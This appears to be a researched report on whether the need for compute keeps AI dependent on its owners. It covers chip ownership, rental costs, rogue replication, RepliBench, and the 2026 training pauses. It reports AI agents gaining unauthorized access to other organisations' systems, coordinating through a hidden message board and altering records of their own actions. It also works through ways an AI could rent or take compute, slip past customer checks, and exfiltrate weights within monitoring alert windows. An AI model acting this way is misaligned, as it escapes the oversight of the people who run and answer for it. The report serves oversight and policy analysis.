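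China's own chip industry could eventually make smuggling less important, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two obstacles. Export controls on manufacturing equipment make it expensive to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

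### Chips outside the largest companies

About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to smaller or less visible owners. Dozens of *neoclouds*, young companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, may own most of it. Nvidia earned 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls sovereign AI, projects that national governments support to make their countries less dependent on foreign compute. Most sovereign AI customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and private companies often own the chips. Tesla had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

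Some chips aren't in service. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 79,000 processors waiting for electrical capacity.

Epoch AI's count covers only data-centre chips, so it leaves out phones, cars and home computers. There is no good estimate of their combined power for AI, but about 12% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 came from products such as gaming cards. Gaming cards can run small models, but large models are much harder to run on them, because the best cards have about 32 GB of memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights would fill 25 of them. Home internet connections are also far slower than the links between chips in a data centre.

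### Is concentration rising?

Ownership became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the trend may be weakening. Through most of 2025, Nvidia's large cloud customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue, not counting Meta. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, they made up only slightly more than half with Meta included, and Nvidia said that other customers had led its growth. This evidence covers only one company's sales in a single quarter, and it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

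Use is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's share of all the AI compute ever sold rose from about 6% at the end of 2024 to 9% a year later. In an illustrative scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Growth that fast would require enormous revenue, and existing contracts tie up many of the chips they would need.

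The hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for Nvidia servers, and Google and Amazon can also rely on their own designs. A fall in demand for AI could also help the hyperscalers as buyers, because neoclouds such as Lambda are building data centres for a few very large tenants and might have to sell their chips to richer companies if one of those tenants stopped paying.

More government projects, looser export controls or a stronger Chinese chip industry would spread ownership more widely. Sales of TPUs to outside customers, which Broadcom has begun to arrange, would do the same. Anthropic's contracts with Lambda and Nscale, another neocloud, increase the number of chips that smaller owners hold, but Anthropic will use those chips. Compute could therefore have many more owners while two or three developers use most of it.

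## How much compute could an AI obtain without its owners' consent?

An AI trying to run copies of itself against its developer's wishes could look for chips in four places: the developer's own machines, rented cloud capacity, other people's data centres, and home computers. Renting is included because a cloud company may not know that a paying customer is an AI. Some of these sources are very large, but an AI could use only as much as it could pay for or take without somebody noticing.

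Memory determines the smallest useful amount of compute. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 800 GB of weights, so it needs two servers, which leaves about 480 GB for KV caches. That is enough for roughly 150 instances with 88,000 tokens of text each, or nine to ten per chip. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI also imply about nine per H100e, so the estimates below use nine.

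### The developer's own machines

A developer's machines already have the model loaded on suitable chips, so the weights don't have to be moved. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. A thousandth of that could run about 16,000 instances. Renting that much compute would cost about $42 million a year at recent prices, less than 0.1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

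A developer that watched only its total spending could easily miss a loss of that size, but one that counted its agents would probably notice, because 16,000 is more than half the number Anthropic had running at any one time on its main internal platform in August.

The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were running on compute that OpenAI had supplied. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as a warning. They worry that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' machines, in networks that are difficult to contain, where they would need chips from another source.

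### What renting would cost

Milkweed estimated in 2025 that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 10,000 AI workers running all day need 5,000 H100s, which cost about $100 million a year at $2.30 per chip per hour. Because the AI workers never stop, they do as much work as 30,000 people working eight hours a day. The chips would hold about 45,000 instances, so each "worker" is four or five instances.

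Rents have risen since then. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A year after the low, neocloud customers were paying $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the median advertised price was $3.53. Newer chips don't make the work cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200, which does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100. That comes to about $4.20 an hour per H100e.

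| Rental price | Per H100e-hour | 10,000 workers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $74 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $103 million |
| Neocloud transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $120 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $155 million |
| B200, November 2026 | $4.20 | $184 million |

The true cost could be several times higher, because Milkweed's half-hour figure assumes that an H100 costs $12 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, the $6 that a developer charges for an hour's worth of expert work would pay for 2.2 hours on the chip. If the work takes that long, running 10,000 workers would take about 22,000 H100s and cost $526 million a year. The developer doesn't spend all of the $6 on chips, so the true cost is probably between $120 million and $526 million a year.

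The examples of Claude Opus 4.7 doing analysts' work imply a similar cost. At $7–30 per workday, 10,000 workers running around the clock would cost between $77 million and $329 million a year. AI research could cost much more. Milkweed quotes an average of $123 for an eight-hour agent run on RE-Bench, which would bring the total to $1.3 billion a year, although better reuse of stored input would lower it.

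### Could an AI pay the rent?

The most successful criminals could afford this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, notes that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. One billion dollars would pay for the 10,000 workers for about eight years at the lower cost, or two years at the higher one. But North Korea is a state, and few criminals steal anywhere near as much. Even North Korea could not afford a million workers for long, at $12 billion a year or more. They would also need at least 500,000 H100s, more than half of CoreWeave's entire stock at the end of 2025.

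Lawful work looks far more profitable at first. METR valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the salary of a Google engineer. The 10,000 workers would have 87.6 million hours a year to sell, and 1% of those hours at that rate would cover the $120 million.

But customers have little reason to pay that much when they can buy similar work from a developer for about $6 an hour. At $6, the AI would have to sell 23% of its hours to cover the lower estimate of its costs, and all of them to cover the higher one. Anyone else could also rent the same chips, run an equally good open model and charge less. An AI can't legally own a bank account or sign a contract, so even honest earnings would have to pass through a person or a company.

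### How much is there to rent, and who checks the customer?

About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips, or roughly 3 million H100e, belongs to neoclouds and other smaller owners, and the hyperscalers rent out much more. Very little of it is available at any moment. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity, which customers can rent without a long contract, had sold out for every type of chip. Prices suggest the shortage continued. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year.

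Small amounts of compute are easier to find than thousands of chips with fast links between them. On 3 December 2026, a comparison site's *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* had 82 listings. The cheapest was an AMD chip with 192 GB of memory for $0.50 an hour, and five of these chips together could hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Larger blocks usually come with a negotiated contract. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes a Chinese provider's offer of 128 H100 units for 84,000 yuan each per month. The quoted rate of 14.58 yuan (about $2) per chip per hour implies eight chips in each unit, so the offer covered about 1,000 H100s for five years. To run its 10,000 workers, an AI would need about five such contracts, each costing around $18 million a year.

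A provider that commits chips to one customer for five years wants to know whether that customer can pay, so it has a commercial reason to check who the customer is even if the law doesn't require it. For a small rental, a working payment method is often enough.

The legal requirements are patchy. American companies must not deal with sanctioned people and firms, so they compare customers' names with government lists, and export controls restrict some other customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. ChinaTalk's more recent call for such a rule suggests the proposal never took effect. Banks and payment companies face stricter identity requirements, so they may check a customer more thoroughly than the cloud company does.

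Even a thorough customer check mainly establishes who signed the contract, not whether a person or an AI decides what the rented chips do. An AI that paid its own rental fees would also leave no unexplained bill, so nobody would have a financial reason to investigate unless the money was stolen.

### Other people's data centres and home computers

About 10 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, not counting those the five largest American developers used. A thousandth of them could run 90,000 instances, more than a thousandth of any single developer's chips could. But this compute is spread over many owners, and each group of instances needs at least two linked H100 servers. To get 10,000 H100s, an AI would have to use about 625 such pairs, whose owners expect to use them or rent them out.

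High rents make unauthorized use expensive for the owner and therefore easier to notice. At $2.74 per chip per hour, a pair of eight-chip servers earns about $1,050 a day. An owner who loses that much has a reason to find out why, and customers will complain if their work slows down. An owner with many idle chips might take longer to notice, but the current shortage leaves fewer chips idle.

Home computers have too little memory for large models. Even a gaming card with 32 GB can hold only about 50 billion parameters at four bits each, and the weights of Kimi K3 would take 44 of these cards.

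Splitting a large model across many homes would make it slow, because each token has to pass through all the parts in order. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro is split across 25 cards in different homes, and sending data from one home to the next takes 20 milliseconds. Each token then takes half a second, so an instance generates two tokens per second, a tenth of the speed of DeepSeek's own service.

Unauthorized use of a home computer would also raise the owner's electricity bill. A top gaming card draws nearly 600 watts at full load, so running it all month would use about 400 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $70 at typical American prices. The owner might notice the noise and heat before the bill arrived.

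The table compares what an AI would get from a thousandth of each source. The second and third rows overlap, since rented chips sit in other people's data centres.

| Source | Approximate size | Instances on a thousandth of it | Value of those chips at $2.74 an hour | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own machines (OpenAI) | 1.74 million H100e | 16,000 | $42 million a year | the developer, if it keeps count of its agents |
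| Rented capacity at smaller providers | 3 million H100e | 27,000 | $72 million a year, which the AI pays | the provider or the bank, when checking the customer |
| Other people's data centres | 10 million H100e | 90,000 | $240 million a year | owners who lose income or capacity |
| Home computers | unknown | close to none for large models | not comparable | the household, from noise, heat and electricity use |

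### What open-weight models change

A closed model can run outside its developer's machines only if somebody or something obtains the weights, which the developer guards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it or watch how people use it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, adds that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply.

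A person could deliberately start a population of uncontrolled copies and give them money or chips to begin with. The AI wouldn't need aims of its own or the ability to escape. This doesn't change the amount of compute available, but it greatly increases the number of people who could try to use it this way.

For now, the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones. The Institute put open models four to eight months behind, depending on the test, with the longer lag on METR's long software tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis from May 2026 that also puts the lag at four months. If the lag stays that short, open models will probably be able to do by next summer whatever closed models can do in October. The best open models are also very large. Kimi K3 is far easier to download than to run, because its weights alone need 18 H100s, which takes three eight-GPU servers.

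### How large could an uncontrolled population become?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR found no decisive obstacle to AI agents multiplying outside anyone's control. It thought their population could reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people.

METR's estimate assumes agents that can earn money, obtain compute and avoid being shut down. METR calculated that 5% of the proceeds of one common type of email fraud would come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also estimated that gaming cards made up about 10% of the computing power available for inference, though the best open models have since become too large for such cards.

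At today's rental prices, an income of that size supports the lower end of METR's range. With $300 million a year, agents could rent about 12,500 H100s, enough for 25,000 workers running around the clock by Milkweed's figure. If each hour of work costs $6, the number of workers falls to about 5,700. A population of millions would need either tens of billions of dollars a year or much cheaper AI.

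AI may well get that much cheaper. If the computation needed for the same work falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, as Tadepalli estimates, and rental prices stay the same, $300 million would support between 90,000 and 390,000 workers three years from now. Those workers would be no more capable than today's, and by then the police, the banks and their owners' rivals would have better AI.

A later scenario, *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, is an alternative version of the AI 2027 story in which a capable open model starts to spread in mid-2026. About 100,000 uncontrolled instances are running by November 2026 and about 1 million by April 2027. About 70% of the first 100,000 only earn money, mostly for the people who launched them. In a comment below the scenario, its author argued that the population couldn't exceed a few million because the leading model in the story is so large.

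These numbers are fictional, but the chip rental costs they imply are easy to check. At nine instances per chip, 100,000 instances need about 11,000 H100s, which cost $270 million a year to rent. That is close to the income METR described. A million instances would cost $2.7 billion a year, so within about five months the copies' income would have to grow from that of a large criminal group to that of a state that relies on theft for revenue. This is easier in the scenario because many of the copies start with money and governments run some of them for cyberwarfare.

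### Tests of the skills involved

Researchers have begun to test the skills an AI would need to obtain compute without its owners' consent. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench has 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it and keeping access. On 11 of the 20, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

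The Institute ran these tests in controlled environments, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, in which they had to obtain money and compute. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. The Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

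An average success rate of 60% on separate tasks implies a much lower rate for the whole sequence. If an AI had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert somebody. In its description of RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute says a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that it could.

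The Institute tested models from 2025, and newer ones can do more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports success in later tests but says that an AI acting on its own initiative would face more barriers.

Avoiding notice may be one of the hardest parts of obtaining compute without consent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* finds that agents can recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write, but are significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent will do. This weakness would limit a large population of copies more than a small one, because using more chips gives more owners, providers and banks a chance to notice them.

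## Does the need for compute make AI depend on the people who own it?

The idea that AI will stay dependent on the people who own its chips combines four claims:

1. Running copies takes compute.
2. Compute takes people, who power the chips, repair them and build new ones.
3. Those people could refuse.
4. They would refuse in time.

If any of these is false, the need for compute gives little protection. The evidence is much better for some than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own models in 2026, so refusal is clearly possible, but it is harder to show that refusal would come early enough.

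### How much compute would an AI need?

Every instance needs a chip with enough memory, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Their owner can count them, lock them up and disconnect them. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Model weights are much harder to control than chips, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. OpenAI thinks compute may limit the pace of research more in future, as AI removes other bottlenecks.

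But the same work needs less compute every year. If the amount falls 2.5-fold annually, as Tadepalli estimates, work that takes 10,000 H100e today will take 640 in three years, and a few hundred chips are much easier to rent or hide.

The owners' chips benefit from the same improvement, though. A company that used AI to look for intruders could also run 16 times as many copies, so an AI with a thousandth of the company's compute would be as outnumbered as before. The company's advantage in numbers helps when the result depends on relative strength, such as when one side searches software for flaws and the other repairs them. It doesn't help against harms that a small group can cause no matter how many copies oppose it.

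Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one or a few AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic. He also doubts that companies and governments with stronger AIs would use them to protect the world from weaker ones.

Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from early 2023 could run such an AI at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the program efficient. In that case, the owners of data centres would have no control over it. By early 2023, people had reportedly bought 130,000 of the graphics cards he had in mind, mostly for home use. But his estimate is for a kind of program that nobody has written yet. For now, even a small group of capable copies needs equipment that almost no household owns.

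Karnofsky's argument relied on hundreds of millions of copies, but a few very able ones might be enough to do great damage or deceive an important official. Holding power afterwards takes far more work, because a government has to collect taxes, settle disputes and watch for rebellion every day. A few dozen copies couldn't do all of that alone, but they could persuade or trick people into giving them more compute. They would still depend on the owners of that compute, who wouldn't know what they were supporting.

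### Could AI keep its own chips running?

An AI that destroyed human industry would soon lose its own electricity, unless it could replace the people who run the power stations and make the chips. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calls AI that could do this a *self-sufficient AI population*. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as AIs and machines that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power supplies and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips, and eventually invent new technology as materials ran short, which current systems clearly can't do.

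Byrnes thinks an AI could start with very little hardware. He imagines an Earth without people, where an AI has one server, one solar cell and one robot that it controls remotely. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. Each chip they salvage can run another copy of the AI. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and Byrnes expects chips to last for decades if the AI looks after them, so it would have a long time to learn to make new ones.

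He also expects a minimal chip industry to be much simpler than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs low. The machines that print the finest circuits today are extremely hard to build. An AI could instead draw the circuits with electron beams, which is more precise and needs simpler machines. This method is so slow that the AI might need millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometres, which no human company would pay for.

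The story depends on how much compute each robot needs. Byrnes himself writes that it "basically falls apart" if controlling one robot in real time takes 10,000 high-end chips. At that rate, the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could control only 1,600 robots, and each robot would need over 6 megawatts of electricity. If each AI instead needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is Byrnes's own figure, the same chips could run about 300 million AIs at their peak 8-bit speed, or tens of millions at the much lower efficiency that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. Each AI might control several robots if simpler software handled routine movements.

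A critic replied that without people, the electricity grid would fail within days and power stations within weeks or months. Byrnes answered that his AI would use off-grid solar panels. The critic then agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully. Another participant thought that if he were a mind on a computer with 10,000 robots, he would struggle to survive for more than a few years and build new chips. So they disagree mostly about what the AI starts with. Byrnes assumes it has human-level ability on a single chip and robots good enough to build other robots, and neither exists yet.

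In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because their control software is poor, and that AI could improve it quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a fine sense of touch that robots lack, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week.

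To see what Cotra's date requires, suppose companies built 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year. They would have built about 10 million after ten years and 160 million after fourteen. Cotra agrees that a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, so ten years is just about enough if the doubling starts now with robots that are already good enough. Even if each robot lasted only two years, about three quarters of the 10 million would still be working.

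Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also work it out by experiment. Her reply is plausible for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable trades that supply them.

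Lee's date seems more realistic for full self-sufficiency, but AI could need far less human help long before then. Lee agrees that at least a decade earlier, an AI might be able to run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as it told them, though he doubts that people would put up with this. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee expects the number to be in the tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread all over the world.

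If people stopped working, the effect on AI would also come at very different speeds depending on the work. Cutting the power stops a chip at once unless the site has a backup, but a lack of repairs would take weeks or months to have much effect. A lack of new chips would take years, as customers still pay to rent six-year-old A100s. In an emergency, the people who run data centres and power stations therefore matter most, but they would have to know that something was wrong in order to act. Cotra warns that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

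### What happened when developers stopped their own models

The developers' pauses in 2026 came after their models had gained access to other organisations' computers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked four unnamed services in July as well as Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided individually whether each workload could resume.

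OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to an error in the setup of another company's test environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and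 also stopped outside tests of the models' hacking skills. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI stopped both its internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning. This pause is the most relevant because it stopped existing models from running as well as slowing the development of new ones. Some agents must have kept running, however, since OpenAI used teams of them to test its defences before resuming.

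| Developer | What stopped | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | its largest planned training run | until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks | Axios |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Asianet Newsable |

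Neither company seems to have published the cost in dollars, though OpenAI wrote that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's expected spending of $50 billion on compute in 2026 gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the idle chips. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, research compute costs about $68 million a day, and leaving all of it idle for 11 days would waste about $750 million. The actual waste is probably lower because OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work. The estimate leaves out any revenue the company lost by finishing models later.

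Some of the extra resource use is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, so a fixed number of chips can run about a sixth fewer instances. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

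The pauses show that a developer can withhold compute from its own models, even when it expects doing so to be expensive. But the developers chose to pause, so these cases don't show whether a cloud company would cut off a tenant that wanted to continue. They also don't show whether withholding compute would stop an AI that had prepared to resist, for example by placing copies elsewhere. And every pause came after models had done something unauthorized.

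### Would the owners refuse in time?

Owners earn more by running more copies, so an AI may not have to take compute from anyone. Karnofsky expected this in his Cold Takes essay. In his scenario, people do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful because it is profitable. The AIs secretly share an aim, but they mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. People keep using AI despite occasional incidents.

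Events in 2026 partly resemble this, since the incidents led only to short pauses. They show that an owner can profit from a model and still stop it, though they don't show the hidden common aim that Karnofsky assumed. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop models that attack other firms. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But owners can act on this reason only when they can see the misbehaviour, and Karnofsky's AIs would avoid showing any.

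Pausing also gives competitors a chance to get ahead. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It still paused some training that summer, as did OpenAI, so competition doesn't rule out a pause of a few weeks. Nobody has tested whether a company would accept a year-long pause.

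If a developer stops running a model, a rival's chips don't automatically keep it going, because the rival runs its own models. One company can therefore stop a particular AI while the rest of the industry carries on. But if AIs from different companies were cooperating against people, those still running could continue the plan. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify, because each company would then lose less by pausing.

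A cloud company's refusal is easier to get around, since a developer can move its model's weights to another provider that has enough free chips. But while chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, a large customer that had to move would probably run far fewer copies for months.

Owners may also fail to notice what their models are doing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of their own actions, according to Chan and colleagues. At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on coding agents, long sessions and the training runs it thought most dangerous, and didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

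OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

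If 30,000 agents were running, as at Anthropic in August, they would do 3,750 eight-hour days of work in that hour, before anyone had to stop them. An 800 GB model could also be copied out of the building in an hour over a connection of about 1.8 gigabits per second. The AI couldn't replace its owner's chips that quickly, but it might start running somewhere the owner can't reach.

Monitoring can fail too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified this. In its own tests, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though more difficult routes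 may exist.

Refusing to give AIs compute could be useless if the refusal comes too late. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent property and servers for AIs, which could use them to make money and develop weapons. The sites would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not recognise the danger. Eventually the AIs could be strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

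Switching AI off will also do more harm as people come to rely on it. OpenAI's summer pause affected training and research but did not interrupt service to customers. If AI agents ran payment systems or hospital records, stopping them would hurt people immediately, and an owner with uncertain evidence would be tempted to wait.

The owner might be able to stop only the suspect model and replace it with an older one. The owner would then lose much less by refusing to run the suspect model, but only if somebody had kept the older model available and tested beforehand that it could do the work. Switching would also help less if the older model had the same hidden aims.

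### How chips differ from followers

Hume's despot had to persuade his guards, who, like any leader's human followers, could judge their orders, talk to each other and desert. A chip runs whatever program it receives, so when copies of an AI replace the followers, only the people who control the chips can still refuse, and there are far fewer of them than there were followers.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only five data-centre operators with the same 1% chance, it has a 95% chance of going ahead. To give as much protection as the 1,000 people, each operator would need an 87% chance of refusing. Real people don't decide independently, and fear can keep a whole army obedient, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

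Data-centre operators also know less than followers do about what they are helping to carry out. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows what the order means, but an operator may see only a paying customer whose machines are busy. Electricity workers know even less about what their power is used for. All of these workers might keep an AI running even though they would oppose its plan if they knew about it.

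Each operator has much more power than a follower, though, because it can stop every copy on its machines within minutes, while a soldier who refuses orders removes only one soldier. If no other chips are available, an AI can't replace those machines as easily as a ruler replaces a deserter. Dependence on compute is therefore a strong check when the operators are alert and independent of the AI's aims, but it relies on only a few people.

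### Owners who no longer need people

Hadshar argues that the same change could mean the owners no longer need other people. An owner who wanted to seize power wouldn't have to steal compute or hide from the people who run the data centre.

Chan and colleagues argue that automating important functions of the state could reduce the human support needed to seize or consolidate power. They cite *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 work on this danger by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They also worry that people with privileged or secret access to the best models might use them to persuade key decision-makers. In their view, the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

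At the end of 2025, OpenAI could probably support millions of worker-equivalents. That is enough in number to staff a large government's offices, but the AI could do only part of the work, and it couldn't replace police officers and soldiers without machines to act for it. Lee doubts that AI could be self-sufficient because it lacks durable, skilful robots. A would-be dictator faces the same obstacle, but it may not last as long, because the armed drones that Amodei worries about don't need robotic hands that can do skilled work.

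The remaining protection depends on who owns the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so the owners could cut them off if they learned of a plot. Google owns chips, data centres and models, so no outside owner could cut off most of its AI, though its electricity suppliers and the government could still intervene. A government that turned against its own citizens would be the hardest to stop, because it could order companies to keep the chips running.

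Other owners would also have AI. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. In May 2026, open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and a lead of a few months may not be enough to overcome everyone else. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, four months could become a very large lead, and the followers would still need enough chips to use their own AI.

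One safeguard is to require AI systems to follow the law. If every copy refused to take part in a coup, they would supply some of the judgement that human followers used to provide. An owner with access to the weights could try to train this behaviour out, so somebody independent would have to check which model was running. The copies would also tend to make the same decisions because they share weights, so if one copy wrongly accepted an order, thousands of others probably would too.

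Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share key information about the AI they use, including the documents that set out how a model should behave. They also suggest that governments give citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can detect and document unlawful uses, and buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. A court or parliament working at human speed would struggle to supervise an administration with millions of AI workers.

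### Ways to strengthen the check

Companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, so outsiders may not notice how much of their research AI has taken over. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report this. They find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what companies must measure.

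The reports could include AI's share of research contributions and how a company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. They could also cover how the company decides to give AI more internal work, how it supervises that work and what has gone wrong. The most useful addition for detecting unauthorized copies would be a count of running instances, with the purpose of each group. The owner could compare this count with the load on its chips and investigate any difference.

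A company could leave things out of its own reports. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that independent auditors or government bodies test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies. Regulators already supervise American nuclear plants and banks in similar ways. A small group of owners has few people who could notice a problem and object, and inspectors would add more.

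Governments could also limit how quickly companies expand automated research. A company might have to show that it can monitor its AI researchers before it runs more of them, or keep capabilities from growing faster than a set rate. A limit on chips alone would gradually lose its effect. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a company allowed 100,000 H100e for AI researchers could run almost 16 times as many of them after three years. To keep the number of AI researchers constant, the government would have to cut the allowance to 6,400 H100e.

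Chan and colleagues propose that governments work with data-centre operators and AI companies on emergency procedures, including ways to pause particular research workloads. They cite *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and others, for this proposal. A data-centre operator usually knows who rents a machine but not which program is running on it. Without more information, the operator could stop a suspect group of agents only by disconnecting the customer's machines, perhaps including those that serve hospitals or banks. It would probably hesitate to do that on weak evidence.

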